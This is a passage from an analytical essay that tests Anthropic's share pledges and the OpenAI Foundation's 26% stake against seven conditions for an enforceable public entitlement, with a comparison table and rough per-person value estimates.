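Anthropic also announced that roughly 20% of its shares would be "dedicated to the public good". According to Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), the new fund accounts for 5%. The rest comes from the co-founders, who pledged when they started the company to donate 80% of their equity, and from a programme in which the company matches shares pledged by employees. About half the employees take part. At the IPO price, 20% of the company is worth about $300 billion, or $37 for each person in the world.

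Reports differ slightly over what the co-founders promised. The announcement refers to 80% of their equity, while Fortune (2026) reported that they would donate 80% of their wealth. The two amounts may be much the same today, but they would differ if a co-founder sold half her shares and bought property with the proceeds. Because the pledge is not a contract with anyone, nobody is likely to ask a court which version she has to keep.

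Nobody outside the group decides when the co-founders give or to whom. No particular charity can sue to enforce a promise to give to charity in general. The record of the Giving Pledge is a weak reason for caution, because the co-founders are different people and their commitment is unusually public. However, Weinberg writes in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company reported a charitable expense to prospective investors, so at least part of its giving already appears in its accounts.

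Even if the co-founders give away four-fifths of their equity as promised, they can keep their voting majority, because their 50.1% of the votes comes from a share that has no claim on profits. This is the strongest support for Gary Marcus's complaint about control.

A pledge to charity can also give the charity a legal claim, but it gives none to the people exposed to the risk. If an Anthropic co-founder signed a binding agreement to give $1 billion to a group of hospitals in Nairobi, the hospitals could sue her for failing to pay. Anthropic's systems endanger the patients there as much as anyone else. A patient might get excellent treatment because of the gift, but could not demand it, and would have no say if the hospitals spent the money on a car park.

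The hospitals might also hesitate to criticise their donor. In *Gilded Giving 2026*, Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2026) complain that very rich donors decide whether and how to serve the public while being "accountable to almost no one". They are writing about American philanthropy in general, but the worry is more serious when the donors run an AI company and some of the likely recipients are nonprofits that study what AI companies do.

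### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's main benefit to the public comes through the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that controls the company. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the foundation holds 26% of the business under an October 2025 restructuring, which also removed OpenAI's earlier cap on investors' profits. *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts the latest valuation OpenAI has sought from private investors at $1.25 trillion, an asking price that no market has tested. If the foundation's stake is still 26%, it would be worth $325 billion at that valuation, or about $41 for each person in the world.

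The foundation already has its shares, whereas Anthropic's fund may not. Because the foundation is a nonprofit, OpenAI's commercial arm cannot simply take the shares back. Charity law requires the foundation to use them for its stated purposes, and state attorneys general can enforce that law. A memorandum with California's attorney general also confirms that the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company, and it lets the foundation's safety committee halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Republicans should care more about the power to halt a release than about the money, because that power is a check on the danger itself.

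It is harder to tell how well the check works. Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor interviewed by Stokel-Walker, thinks the settlement protects the public better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and she says "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Two directors are partial exceptions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

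OpenAI's history gives another reason for doubt. In November 2023 its board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. Employees revolted and investors objected. Within four days he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety, had led to the dismissal. Still, directors who remember that week may hesitate to use their powers again.

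The foundation's grants have the same limitation as a gift to the Nairobi hospitals. A research institute with a signed grant agreement may be able to insist on its money, but the people in danger cannot, and an applicant whom the foundation turns down has no right to a different answer. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes OpenAI's charter as saying that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A person who is owed a fiduciary duty can normally enforce it in court, but a member of humanity cannot enforce this one.

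### Proposals, offers and promises

OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in April 2026. The fund may be a good idea, but it is not a pledge, because OpenAI was asking a government to act and would not break any promise if the government did nothing. If a legislature created the fund and gave every citizen a legal right to a payment from it, the fund could meet more of the seven conditions for a secured entitlement than anything else in this section. But like Alaska's dividend, it would leave out people in other countries, and a later legislature could cut it.

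OpenAI has also reportedly offered equity to the US government. An offer is closer to a pledge, but the recipient would be a government, and whether any citizen gained would depend on what the government did with the shares. A state that owns part of an AI company also makes money when the company does, but it is supposed to regulate the company and make it pay what it owes. A finance minister counting on the dividends, or on selling the stake before an election, might not welcome a regulator's decision to halt the company's best-selling model.

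President Trump has talked with AI executives about giving something back to the public. These talks are weaker than a proposal or an offer because they have so far produced no terms that anyone could keep or break. Someone using the discounting view can still give them a small value, since they may produce such terms later.

Elon Musk's promise of shares in SpaceX, which develops AI as well as rockets, to American children is a pledge in the ordinary sense. The promise is at least made to a specific group, but it excludes children in other countries, who may face the same danger from the company's AI. Musk could secure the benefit more easily than most donors could, by putting shares into accounts that the children own.

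### The pledges against the seven conditions

The table applies the same test to the three arrangements with the clearest terms. It omits the proposal, the offer and the talks because they have not yet created anything to enforce. Musk's promise would do about as well as the co-founders' pledge, except that it comes closer to identifying who should benefit.

| Condition | Anthropic's fund | Anthropic co-founders' 80% | OpenAI Foundation's 26% |
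|---|---|---|---|
| Identified holders | Not met: the announcement names no recipients | Not met: the co-founders choose | Not met: the foundation chooses |
| Amount or formula | Partly met: a share of the company, but no sum for any recipient | Partly met: a share of their equity, but no sum for any recipient | Partly met: a known stake, but no sum for any recipient |
| Outside enforcer | Not met for the exposed | Not met for the exposed | Partly met: attorneys general can enforce charity law |
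| No withdrawal by the giver alone | Not met: Anthropic owns the fund | Not met | Partly met: the company cannot take the shares back, but the foundation decides each grant |
| Assets set aside | Not met, even after a transfer, while Anthropic controls the fund | Not met until they donate | Met: a nonprofit holds the shares |
| A way to contest decisions | Not met | Not met | Not met: nobody has a right to a grant |
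| Enforcer under the holders' control | Not met | Not met | Barely met: Californians elect their attorney general, but most of the exposed live elsewhere |
| Status in early December 2026 | Pledged; approval unconfirmed | Pledged | Shares already held |

OpenAI's arrangement answers the republican objection better than Anthropic's, mainly because it uses a separate nonprofit. This doesn't show which company has better intentions. Anthropic could do as well by giving its 5% to an independent charity or trust, and OpenAI's foundation could still spend its money badly.

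Anthropic might object that the table overlooks its legal form. It is a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI's commercial arm is, and according to its S-1 it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its public mission and "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct", who surely include the exposed. However, Delaware law, which governs the company, lets stockholders with a large enough holding sue over this duty but gives no such right to the others whose interests the company must balance. Experts told Ortutay that the company also has wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it benefits society.

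Putting a promise in a prospectus does not help much either. Google included its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in the prospectus for its 2004 IPO, but the words were not legally binding. Investors can sue if a prospectus misleads them about what they are buying, but a translator who lost her job to AI and never bought a share has no such claim.

### Why the companies want flexibility

Anthropic says it chose a company of its own over a 501(c)(3), the usual form of American tax-exempt charity, because it wants to be able to move between different kinds of giving and thinks the pace of AI progress may call for bolder measures than it has tried so far. This is a serious reason. Nobody in 2026 knows whether the people worst affected in 2031 will be translators or radiographers, or whether hardly anyone will be affected, and a trust deed that named translators could pay the wrong people for decades.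 Anthropic has also said that the fund's shares will not pay for lobbying or political giving, which removes one of the more worrying uses of so much money.

But flexibility about how to spend money is different from freedom to keep it. Independent trustees could choose between research grants and monthly payments, and change their minds every year, while the company had no power to take the shares back. The argument from uncertainty supports flexibility about spending, but it gives little reason why Anthropic should own the fund, or why the board should be free to withhold the extra 2% after the company has become more valuable.

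A better defence of the board's discretion is that the other stockholders pay for the 2%, since each addition leaves them with a smaller part of the company. A board that had bound itself in advance might also have to hand over shares just when it needed them to raise money for safety work. That could justify an emergency exception with conditions an outsider could check, but it is a less persuasive reason for having no obligation at all. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly, and a promise that lapses whenever the board finds it too expensive would fail that test.

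The timing has also made people suspicious. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, set the announcement beside the coming IPO and the public's increasingly negative reaction to AI. A company may do a good thing for mixed reasons, and the co-founders' pledge is much older than the IPO. But the timing does affect the estimate of how likely the company is to keep its pledge, since a pledge that helps calm the public in October may seem less useful two years later.

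Being a public company could have the opposite effect. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, expects that investors and others will ask Anthropic many more questions and that the company will want to answer them, partly to build trust. If he is right, somebody will ask every year what has become of the fund. That makes the money more likely to arrive, but it gives the person waiting for it no more standing to demand it than she had before.

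### What the three views conclude

Someone applying the discounting view has to estimate how much of each pledge will reach the people in danger. For Anthropic's $75 billion, generous guesses are a 0.8 chance that the shares reach the fund and stay there, and a 0.6 chance that the fund then gives them away. If half of what it gives reaches the people exposed to the risk, and that is everyone in the world, the pledge is worth about $18 billion, or $2.25 a person. If a death is valued at $10 million, $2.25 offsets an added risk of dying of about 1 in 4.4 million.

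The guesses hardly affect the result here. Even if every share were certain to reach the public at its full IPO value, the fund would offset a risk of only about 1 in a million. OpenAI's stake, at $41 a person, would offset about 1 in 250,000. If a company's AI added 1 in 100,000 to everyone's chance of dying, the expected loss would be $100 each, which neither company's shares would cover. Valuing every life at $10 million may understate what a few dollars mean to a very poor person, but only a large adjustment would change the result. A defender of either company would have a much stronger argument in the medicines the company hopes AI will produce.

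The pledges look more substantial when the harm is job loss and the money goes to the people who lose their jobs. If Anthropic's fund divided $75 billion among a million displaced workers, each would get $75,000. Given the earlier 0.48 chance that the money is handed out, the expected payment would be $36,000 per worker. With ten million workers, it would be $3,600. On this view, the companies could improve their case considerably just by saying whom they intend to pay.

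The entitlement-only view currently gives no weight to any of the pledges, because the people exposed to the risks can't claim anything under them. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake is secured property, but it belongs to the foundation rather than to those people. The verdict would change for particular people if, for example, Anthropic gave an independent trust enough stock to pay $20,000 to each worker who met published conditions, and the workers could sue the trustees.

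On the mixed view, the pledges count for about as much as they do on the discounting view, at least for now. Few people rely on payments from either company, so the payments give the companies little power over anyone. The two views would reach different judgments if Anthropic's fund began sending the translator $1,000 a month. She would be much better off than she is with only a pledge, but the company's freedom to make adjustments, which it values, would then include the power to stop paying her rent.
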